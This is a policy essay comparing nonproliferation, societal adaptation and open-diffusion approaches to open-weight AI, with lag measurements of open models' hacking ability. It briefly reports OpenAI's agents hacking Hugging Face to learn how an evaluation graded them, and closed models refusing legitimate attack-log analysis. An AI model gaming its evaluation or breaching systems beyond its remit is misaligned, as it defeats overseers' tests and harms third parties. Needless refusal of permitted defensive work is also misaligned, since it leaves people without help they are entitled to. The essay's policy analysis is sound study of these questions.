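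According to Lawfare, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the US order to Anthropic, under a licence that let any company download it and run it on its own hardware. The release shows how quickly customers can find an alternative, but not that the order backfired, since Z.AI had presumably prepared the release beforehand. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and that independent measures put the model within one generation of the US frontier.

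The release of a rival model undermines a restriction only if that model has the same dangerous capability. A model that matches the most advanced systems at coding may be much less useful for biology, particularly if its developer filtered the training data. This is a reason to control specific capabilities rather than general performance.

An essay in Just Security calls controls on open models "porous and ineffective" and argues that the form of release should depend on each model's risks. A second Just Security essay also questions whether export controls can decide who leads in AI, but says they may provide extra time. For someone worried about pandemics, that extra time may justify a narrow restriction, provided governments use the time to improve their defences.

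Agreement between countries could slow the spread further. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith argues that both governments have an interest in working together because neither country would be safe from an engineered virus released in the other. Developers can also delay releases without a treaty, as Z.AI did when it held back GLM-5.3 for testing before eventually publishing the weights.

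## The case for adapting society to capabilities that spread

Dangerous capabilities tend to spread despite limits, because another developer can usually train an equivalent model sooner or later. The second camp therefore wants governments to prepare society for the capabilities that do spread. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, meaning reducing the expected harm from a capability while taking its existence and spread as given. They compare it to climate policy, where cutting emissions reduces warming and adaptation limits the damage from the warming that still happens.

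### Why limits lose force

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement limits on capabilities, but they expect those limits to achieve less over time. The computing power to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a capability that cost $100 million to create would cost $100,000 after six years. A regulator that began by monitoring a few large companies would eventually have to monitor start-ups, universities and perhaps individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

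The regulator could instead control only the most advanced models at any given time. This would keep the number of regulated companies manageable, but each new generation of models would free the previous one from control, even if those older models were good enough to help someone attack a power grid.

Safeguards can fail too. Users can strip them from open weights, and Mistral, a French developer, has released some weights without them so that users could test their own. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers on request. Even when safeguards work, a filter that blocks questions about virology hinders medical students as well as terrorists. If laboratories and DNA manufacturers already stop dangerous orders, it is less risky for a developer to let its model answer more of those questions.

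### The path from a model to its harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide this path into five steps. Someone creates a capability (development), it becomes available to users (diffusion), and someone applies it in a way that could cause harm, deliberately or by accident (use). The initial harm is the first damaging event, and the impact is the further damage that follows from it.

Capability-modifying interventions act before development or diffusion, while adaptation acts before one of the three later steps. Avoidance makes harmful use rarer, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when it does succeed. The table applies this to one of the team's examples, a terrorist attack on critical infrastructure, with a power grid as the target.

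| Step | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer trains a model that can find and exploit software flaws | Leaving out the most dangerous abilities |
| Diffusion | A terrorist group gets access to the model | Staged release, vetted customers |
| Use | The group uses it to attack a power grid | *Avoidance:* agreements to track and prosecute attackers, better detection of intruders |
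| Initial harm | The power goes off | *Defence:* AI tools that find and fix flaws, shared warnings between operators |
| Impact | Hospitals and businesses lose electricity, and people may die | *Remedy:* backup generators, drills for restarting the grid, compensation |

Avoidance can make an attack harder or riskier for the attacker. A prison sentence counts as avoidance, even though it comes after the attack, because the prospect of prison may stop people from trying. If the group attacks anyway, the outcome depends on whether the grid operator has already fixed the flaw. If it has not, a hospital's generator can keep its operating theatres running while engineers restart the grid.

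The three kinds of adaptation multiply each other's effects. Suppose there are 100 attempted attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success does $200 million of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. Halving all three numbers cuts it to $125 million. If defence has no effect and only the other two numbers are halved, the loss still falls to $250 million. But if the capability then spreads so widely that there are eight times as many attempts, the $125 million rises to $1 billion again. Adaptation therefore has to keep improving as a capability spreads.

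Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well each would work. Some of the remedies are crude. If AI-generated media misleads voters, for example, the last resort is to hold the election again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. The framework also covers harm without an attacker. For example, institutions may gradually hand important decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until nobody can properly oversee those decisions. Avoidance in this case could mean limiting automation in certain government roles until the systems have proved trustworthy.

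It is hard to know which of these threats to prepare for. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the election manipulation many people had expected from AI had not materialised. The harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health, however, had surprised most observers, and a government that had prepared only for election manipulation would have missed it.

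### Resilience as the capacity to adapt

For this reason Bernardi and colleagues care about a society's general ability to adapt as well as about particular measures. They describe adaptation as a cycle with three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Find possible responses and compare their costs and benefits.
3. Put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work, then start again.

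Resilience, in their sense, is the capacity to keep running this cycle. For example, a hospital's backup generator is an adaptation, while resilience is the health ministry's ability to notice a new threat, work out that generators would help, pay for them and check that they start.

Information for the cycle can come before a model exists, such as from reports of large training runs, or later, from tests, usage data and incidents. Early information is especially useful because it leaves more time to respond. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws became common.

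Societies have adapted to a widespread technology before. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay to the paper, describes how road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones made crashes less deadly, while speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving made dangerous driving less common. Cars had been on the roads for decades by then, which suggests that adaptation can work but can also be slow. Governments also took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The causes of AI's harms are often less direct than those of lung cancer, so even the first step of the cycle may be slow.

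Much of this work needs no agreement with other countries, unlike a limit on open-weight models. For example, a backup generator in a London hospital works regardless of which models a developer in Beijing publishes. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presents resilience as a competitive advantage, because a country's net gain from AI is the benefits minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

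### The adaptation buffer

Adaptation takes time, and society has some because the most advanced models gain new capabilities before widely available models do. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) calls the period in between an adaptation buffer. During it, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. Its length varies by capability.

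Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, responds to the proposal to treat dangerous AI like fissile material. She agrees that misuse could be catastrophic, but distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed level of capability. The world's best model keeps getting more expensive to train, so only a few companies can build it, and a government can watch them. But the cost of matching any particular model falls quickly. To prevent a novice from making smallpox, a government would have to restrict a fixed capability that gets cheaper every year. Nuclear controls would face the same problem if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until an ordinary plot of land contained enough. Inspectors would have to search more and more places and would still miss some.

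A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability through limited restrictions, which Toner supports, or by forecasting a capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner. In 2025 Toner thought it was already clear that models able to help novices make known pathogens were coming. Preparations could include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses. For cyberattacks, they could include training infrastructure operators and building the newest models into defensive software before attackers get similar models.

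The buffer helps only if people use it to prepare. If a city's water company needs 18 months to replace vulnerable software and the buffer is 12 months, delaying the release of an open model by six months could prevent an attack. If the company hasn't started replacing the software, the same delay only postpones the attack by six months. This gives the two camps some common ground on temporary restrictions.

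Toner's idea works less well when a capability is widely available as soon as it appears. Someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer of time to adapt. Toner is also less confident that adaptation would help against an AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience of managing machines more capable than themselves.

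### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, favour resilience for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should treat AI like electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, even if the models improve quickly, because companies have to turn models into products, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. This leaves institutions time to respond.

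Criminals can skip most of these steps, so slow adoption offers little protection against them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They base their argument about misuse instead on where defences work best and whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences belong outside the model, because whether an output is harmful often depends on context the model lacks. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. An attacker can also split a crime into innocent-looking tasks, such as finding an employee's public profile and drafting a friendly message, and combine the results in separate software. Giving the model access to users' private data might make their intentions clearer, but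 would also create a new target for thieves. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some value in training models to refuse, since it deters casual misusers.

The argument is convincing for phishing, where the harmful request looks just like a legitimate one. It is weaker for a request to make a virus spread more easily, because a provider could vet the few scientists with good reasons to ask.

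Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nonproliferation concentrates power and leaves society with brittle protection. Limiting powerful models to a few companies would increase monoculture, the reliance on the same few systems that let computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' staff would have enough access to study the models deeply. If the weights then leaked, society would face the capability suddenly, with few other defences in place. A government could avoid this last problem by preparing for a capability's spread while restricting it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nonproliferation draws attention away from other defences. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about politics that they do not test.

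Most of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. These include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts in government, building early-warning systems and helping defenders adopt AI. Others, such as encouraging open-weight releases and dividing authority among several regulators, are more contentious. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously.

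### How the argument has changed since 2025

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) considered whether AI is a normal technology. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson accepted much of their economic argument but thought AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify extraordinary restrictions. They replied in May that restrictions would gain a few months at most, and that gaining more time would require steadily more intrusive ones. They pointed to fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet they became a core tool for defenders. They also admitted that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers at one point able to knock major shopping sites offline.

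Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have since become less confident about cybersecurity. They wrote *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* after hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In it, they said they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now consider it plausible that AI agents will tip the balance towards attackers.

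This revision matters because in 2025 they argued that restricting such tools would backfire unless the balance between attack and defence changed. If it does change, a temporary restriction becomes easier to justify by their own reasoning, although they still emphasise helping defenders.

In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, and called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

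### Where adaptation may fall short

For some attacks there may be no affordable defence. If a country has 1,000 power and water companies, each with a 99% chance of withstanding a new kind of attack, ten will fail on average. The chance that none will fail is about 0.004% if the failures are independent. Separate networks and spare equipment can keep those failures local, but a pandemic that starts in one place can spread everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a would-be bioterrorist also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene on each of these. If that still leaves too much risk, and protecting everyone from an engineered virus would cost far more than withholding a narrow capability, withholding it is the better choice for as long as the restriction holds.

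Adaptation can also be unfair. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but those costs fall on others. If a new hacking tool makes 5,000 hospitals each spend an extra $200,000 a year on security, together they pay $1 billion a year for a risk they did not choose. The developer pays nothing, which gives it less reason to delay a dangerous release. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same problem in the history of steamboats, mines and meatpacking, where companies neglected safety while others bore the costs, until regulation made the companies pay. Narayanan and Kapoor already suggest taxing AI companies to support the arts and journalism. A similar tax could fund hospital security, and liability or compensation could also shift some of the cost, but a government would struggle to collect from a foreign developer that gives its model away.

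Society may also have too little time to adapt. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits constrain its progress. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) allows for one large exception, a break in the trend such as AI that rapidly improves itself. Toner is not optimistic about a world that must handle several new threats within a few years.

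Slow adoption can make this problem worse. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society. That is reassuring for someone worried about losing a job next year, but hospitals and water companies will adopt defensive AI just as slowly, while a small criminal group can start using a new model on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the US government is good at the legislation, funding and coordination that resilience requires.

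Özcan and colleagues want governments to build resilience before they have clear evidence of catastrophic misuse. Backup generators and stockpiled masks are useful in many emergencies, so a government can buy them without knowing which model will cause trouble. Replacing the software that runs a power grid takes longer and depends more on knowing the threat. If new capabilities spread faster than operators can replace such software, adaptation will have to rely on remedies, or on restrictions that slow the spread.

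## The case for open diffusion under ordinary law

A restriction that gives society time to adapt also limits who can use AI in the meantime. The third camp thinks that, for most models, the extra time isn't worth the lost access. It would let those models spread and punish people who use them to do harm, rather than regulate the technology itself. Its supporters argue that wide access spreads power, equips defenders, lets outsiders inspect the models and protects countries whose foreign suppliers might cut them off.

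### The open letter of July 2026

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the Linux Foundation, argued much of this case in an open letter on 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). They compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. With open weights, a start-up or university can build on an advanced model without training its own, keep control of its data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories admit that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

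They ask policymakers for four things:

- more computing power for start-ups and researchers;
- investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluations;
- no "premature restrictions" on open models;
- narrow rules against unlawful copying of closed models, which would leave distillation legal as a general technique.

The letter favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but it does not claim that ordinary law is enough for every model.

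Support for the letter grew quickly. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August and described Microsoft as the organiser. Microsoft's later copy of the letter (2026) has about 270 names, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. OpenAI's signature is a little surprising because, two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

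Many signatories stand to make money from open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have the opposite incentive, because they sell access to closed models and free rivals could push down their prices. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has suggested that extra scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments, but they are not enough to determine who is right.

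### Defence and the concentration of power

One incident that month supports the argument about defence. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, which refused because of security concerns. Axios reports that it then used open models it could run itself. Closed providers could reduce this problem by vetting security teams in advance, but a company already under attack may not have time to apply.

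*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (Stimson Center, 2026), an essay from a Washington think tank, makes a broader complaint about limits on access. It concerns Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected companies so they could repair their own systems. In June, it released Fable, a public version that passed risky requests to a weaker model. At first, Anthropic did not tell users when it did this because it suspected distillation. Three days after the release, the US export order led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone, because restricting only foreigners was too complicated.

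The Stimson Center objects that such limits let a few companies and officials decide who can use AI and which questions it will answer. Officials could also use safety rules to punish a company they dislike, a worry that grew because Anthropic had recently clashed with the government over military uses of its models. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the Stimson Center also argues that restrictions draw attention and money away from other defences. Organisations already struggle to fix known software flaws as fast as people report them, yet the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027. Still, the Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, a position close to that of the second camp.

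Open weights distribute power only partly, because someone who downloads a model as large as Kimi K3 still needs a rack of expensive chips to run it, probably from one of a few manufacturers. Openness can also lead many developers to rely on the same models. Developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular open model can carry over into the products built on it.

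### Countries that want AI they control

Many governments took the June export order as proof that Washington has a "kill switch" for the AI they use. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a June workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, reports that this worried them more than the models' dangerous abilities. Few governments expect to build everything themselves, and they are more likely to combine guaranteed access to foreign models with domestic alternatives, including open-weight models they have modified. In July, 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026).

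For these countries, the irreversibility that worries the first camp is an advantage. A health ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it regardless of what Washington or Beijing decides. But the model will become outdated, and the ministry still depends on someone else to release a newer one. Just Security reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. China's draft export catalogue makes future releases less certain. Sharma adds that Chinese companies can give the weights away and sell the technology around them, which creates a new dependence.

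Just Security uses the same download figures to argue against restricting American open models, since foreign users would build on Chinese ones instead. This is plausible for ordinary uses. The Stanford memo notes that "good enough" AI may serve many national purposes, but that some tasks will require access to frontier models.

### The marginal-risk test

An open model that explains how a virus spreads adds little danger if Wikipedia has the same explanation. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this added danger marginal risk and proposes six steps for assessing it. The table applies those steps to one of the paper's cases, using AI to find software flaws automatically.

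| Step | Assessment in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states use AI to find flaws they can exploit |
| Assess the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw |
| Assess existing defences | Companies search their own software, reward outsiders who report flaws and use several layers of protection |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding at this with an open model |
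| Consider how easily defences could improve | Defenders can add AI to their tools and have better access to their own systems |
| State the assumptions | Defenders keep getting the best tools and invest in using them, and better models do not tip the balance towards attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. But they found that open models added considerable risk in the case of sexual images made without consent. People could adapt an image model to a particular victim and share the adapted model with others who had no technical skill, and many such models could run on a phone.

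The low rating for software flaws depends on assumptions that better models could prove wrong. Mythos has since shown how good AI can be at exploiting flaws. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a British government estimate from July that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Once an open model matches Mythos, early access will no longer give defenders better tools than attackers have. The rating would then depend on how many flaws defenders had already fixed.

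The estimate of how much harm an open release adds also depends on the comparison. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 serious attacks a year without AI, 120 with closed models, and 125 after someone publishes an open equivalent. The open release adds five attacks a year to the number expected with closed models alone, while AI as a whole adds 25. If another developer then publishes a similar model, it may add none.

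OpenAI faced a similar situation when it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with existing models, including open ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On a test of practical biological knowledge, the larger version of gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Other leading open models did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). On this test, gpt-oss added little, partly because competitors had already published comparable models.

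Comparing each new model with its latest rival can miss the risk that accumulates over a series of releases, which a fixed baseline would capture. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement to estimate the risk without any language models, then estimates how much risk the models add.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. They reviewed seven studies of misuse and found that six had incomplete analyses. These gaps weakened the evidence of added risk, but they didn't show that the risk was low. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open weights as unclear. The third camp would generally publish despite this uncertainty, while the first would hold back the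 most dangerous capabilities until developers had better evidence.

### What existing law can reach

Fraud, blackmail and breaking into computers are crimes whether or not the offender uses AI. Legislatures have also filled some gaps. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

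Organisations that deploy AI are also responsible for much of what it does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. An employer that uses AI to screen applicants must still obey discrimination law. The European Union's new product-liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

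Kapoor and colleagues give a practical reason to focus on deployers and users. The developer of an open model can't monitor what people do with it, so a duty to prevent every harmful use would be difficult or impossible to meet.

Enforcement gets much harder when users are anonymous, and people who run a model on their own computers leave no provider records for the police to follow. Suppose a scam earns $1,000 and the fine is $50,000. If the police catch 5% of scammers, the expected fine is $2,500, which is more than the scam earns. If they catch only 1%, the expected fine drops to $500 and the scam is profitable. Kapoor and colleagues doubt how well laws against fake sexual images will work when people share the images through anonymous or encrypted channels. They think authorities can more realistically act against the distribution of the images and of models tailored to produce them.

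Courts would also find it as hard to collect damages from foreign developers as governments would to collect a tax. Licence terms don't help much either. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. The US government has considered trade restrictions and sanctions against Chinese AI developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). These measures could make it illegal for American companies to use the models, but they wouldn't stop a criminal who already has a copy.

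Victims of some harms can't identify the cause. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a region has 100 cases of some injury a year, and AI raises the number to 130. If nothing distinguishes the extra cases, the chance that AI caused any particular one is 23%. All 130 victims could lose in court, even though AI injured 30 of them. Structural harms are even harder to address in court, because there may be no defendant.

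Ordinary law is weakest against catastrophes. Courts can make a hospital compensate a patient whose tumour it missed, but no offender could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and a terrorist who expects to die has little reason to fear prison. Conspiracy and weapons laws let the police act before an attack, provided they know about the plot.

### Whether openness favours defenders

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that open models can widen access and competition. But he rejects the letter's claim that they necessarily make AI safer or give defenders an advantage, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

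There are good reasons to doubt that publishing model weights helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix all the important ones. Slow repairs, which the Stimson Center itself points out, make this worse, since a tool that finds flaws faster helps attackers immediately but helps defenders only once they have installed the fixes. Large defenders may also have access to the best closed models through vetted programmes, so publishing the weights changes more for criminals than for them, though smaller defenders have more to gain.

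The argument that openness helps defenders is much stronger for software than for biology. A software company can search its code for flaws before anyone else sees it and send a fix to millions of computers. There is no comparable way to update people's immune systems, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best.

### Tiered and safer release

Several proposals would keep most models open but treat the most capable ones differently. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on evidence of its safety. They argue that a single rule would suit the field badly because some of the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Tse and colleagues would base the checks on how far a model is behind the most capable closed models, with standardised tests for models that match them and simpler tests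 for those well below them.

Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) would apply the same mandatory testing to Chinese models as to any others. In August, by contrast, the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary reviews, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

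Mandatory tests could strengthen the largest companies, as the third camp fears. If testing cost $2 million, it would add 2% to a $100 million training budget but about a third to the $6 million or so that Kapoor and colleagues estimated for training the Llama 2 models. Tiered rules reduce this problem by sparing less capable models, though someone still has to decide where each tier begins.

Hedlin proposes instead that the US government pay for safer open models. It would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose models met set standards for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Agencies would favour secure American open models where they needed to customise AI or run it themselves, and closed developers could sell the right to distil their models. This would give hospitals and companies safer models to build on. It would do less to stop a criminal, who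 could still download the least safe model that was capable enough.

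## How fast do capabilities spread?

The three camps disagree partly because they assume that capabilities spread at different speeds. If a dangerous capability takes five years to spread from the leading developers to everyone else, a government has far more time to prepare than if it takes five months.

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to chips that provide more computation per dollar and better algorithms that need less computation to get the same result. In the paper's notation, a developer who invests i dollars gets performance p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h converts money into computation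 and f_a converts computation into performance.

Historical rates of improvement in chips and algorithms roughly explain the ImageNet figures. The computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years, while the computation needed for image classification halved every nine months. Together, those trends cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold over four years, which would bring a $1,000 cost down to about $6.

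Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that developers, including the richest, can train a better model on the same budget.

If training costs fall 3.6-fold a year, a smaller company that spends $10 million on a training run will be able to match what a leading developer gets for $100 million today in about 22 months. A university group with $1 million will get there in about 43 months. But by the time the company catches up, the leader's $100 million will train a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start. The company will still have a tenth of the leader's budget, but it will have the original capability. Toner draws this distinction between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability.

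The example assumes that budgets stay the same. In practice, the leaders have raised theirs, and they keep many of their best methods secret. GPT-4 reportedly cost about 20 times as much to train as GPT-3. Higher spending and secrecy widen the leaders' lead but don't stop the access effect. Performance ceilings narrow the lead. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer gives anyone much of an advantage at that task.

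Some dangerous capabilities may never need a large budget. Pilz and colleagues point out that training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3. A government that watches only the biggest training runs could miss a specialised biological tool.

### How far behind open models are

This model gives no timetable for language models, so researchers measure the lag directly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026.

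The lag grows between releases. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model overall, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because no better open model was released in those 29 days.

Other measures give similar results. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that models can complete.

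The gap shows no clear trend towards zero. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that it briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025. In June, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the gap would disappear on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open model was still three months behind by Raschka's measure.

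All these lags are measured from a closed model's public release. Developers may have had the same capability privately for months before that, so the adaptation buffer could be longer than these lags. But outsiders can use the extra time to prepare only if someone tells them about the capability. Capabilities also take longer to reach ordinary computers. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were up to a year behind the frontier.

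### The lag in hacking

General scores may hide differences in dangerous skills. The four-to-seven-month estimate Hedlin cites for cyber capabilities comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed ones.

AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. The rest fell in between.

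It then tested the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack through a long chain of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts and could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt.

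| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models with similar results on narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Result on The Last Ones | As far as Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a 100-million-token attempt (about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per narrow task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

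In internal tests, AISI had found that open models released from January to September 2025 lagged closed ones by six to ten months. The new range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not the best closed model at hacking even when it was released, so V4-Pro's lag there was more than seven months.

AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it used only a few of them. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, and the test cannot show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. But AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The costs are based on advertised prices, though AISI ran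 the open models through other providers.

The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and AISI could not predict in its study how soon open models would match those two models.

### Kimi K3 and the harder tests

The gap looked much wider when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading US models scored 76.2% on average, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide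 margin*. The most capable models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code they chose on the target, for an average of 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it for any.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, although on a real network someone might notice the earlier failures.

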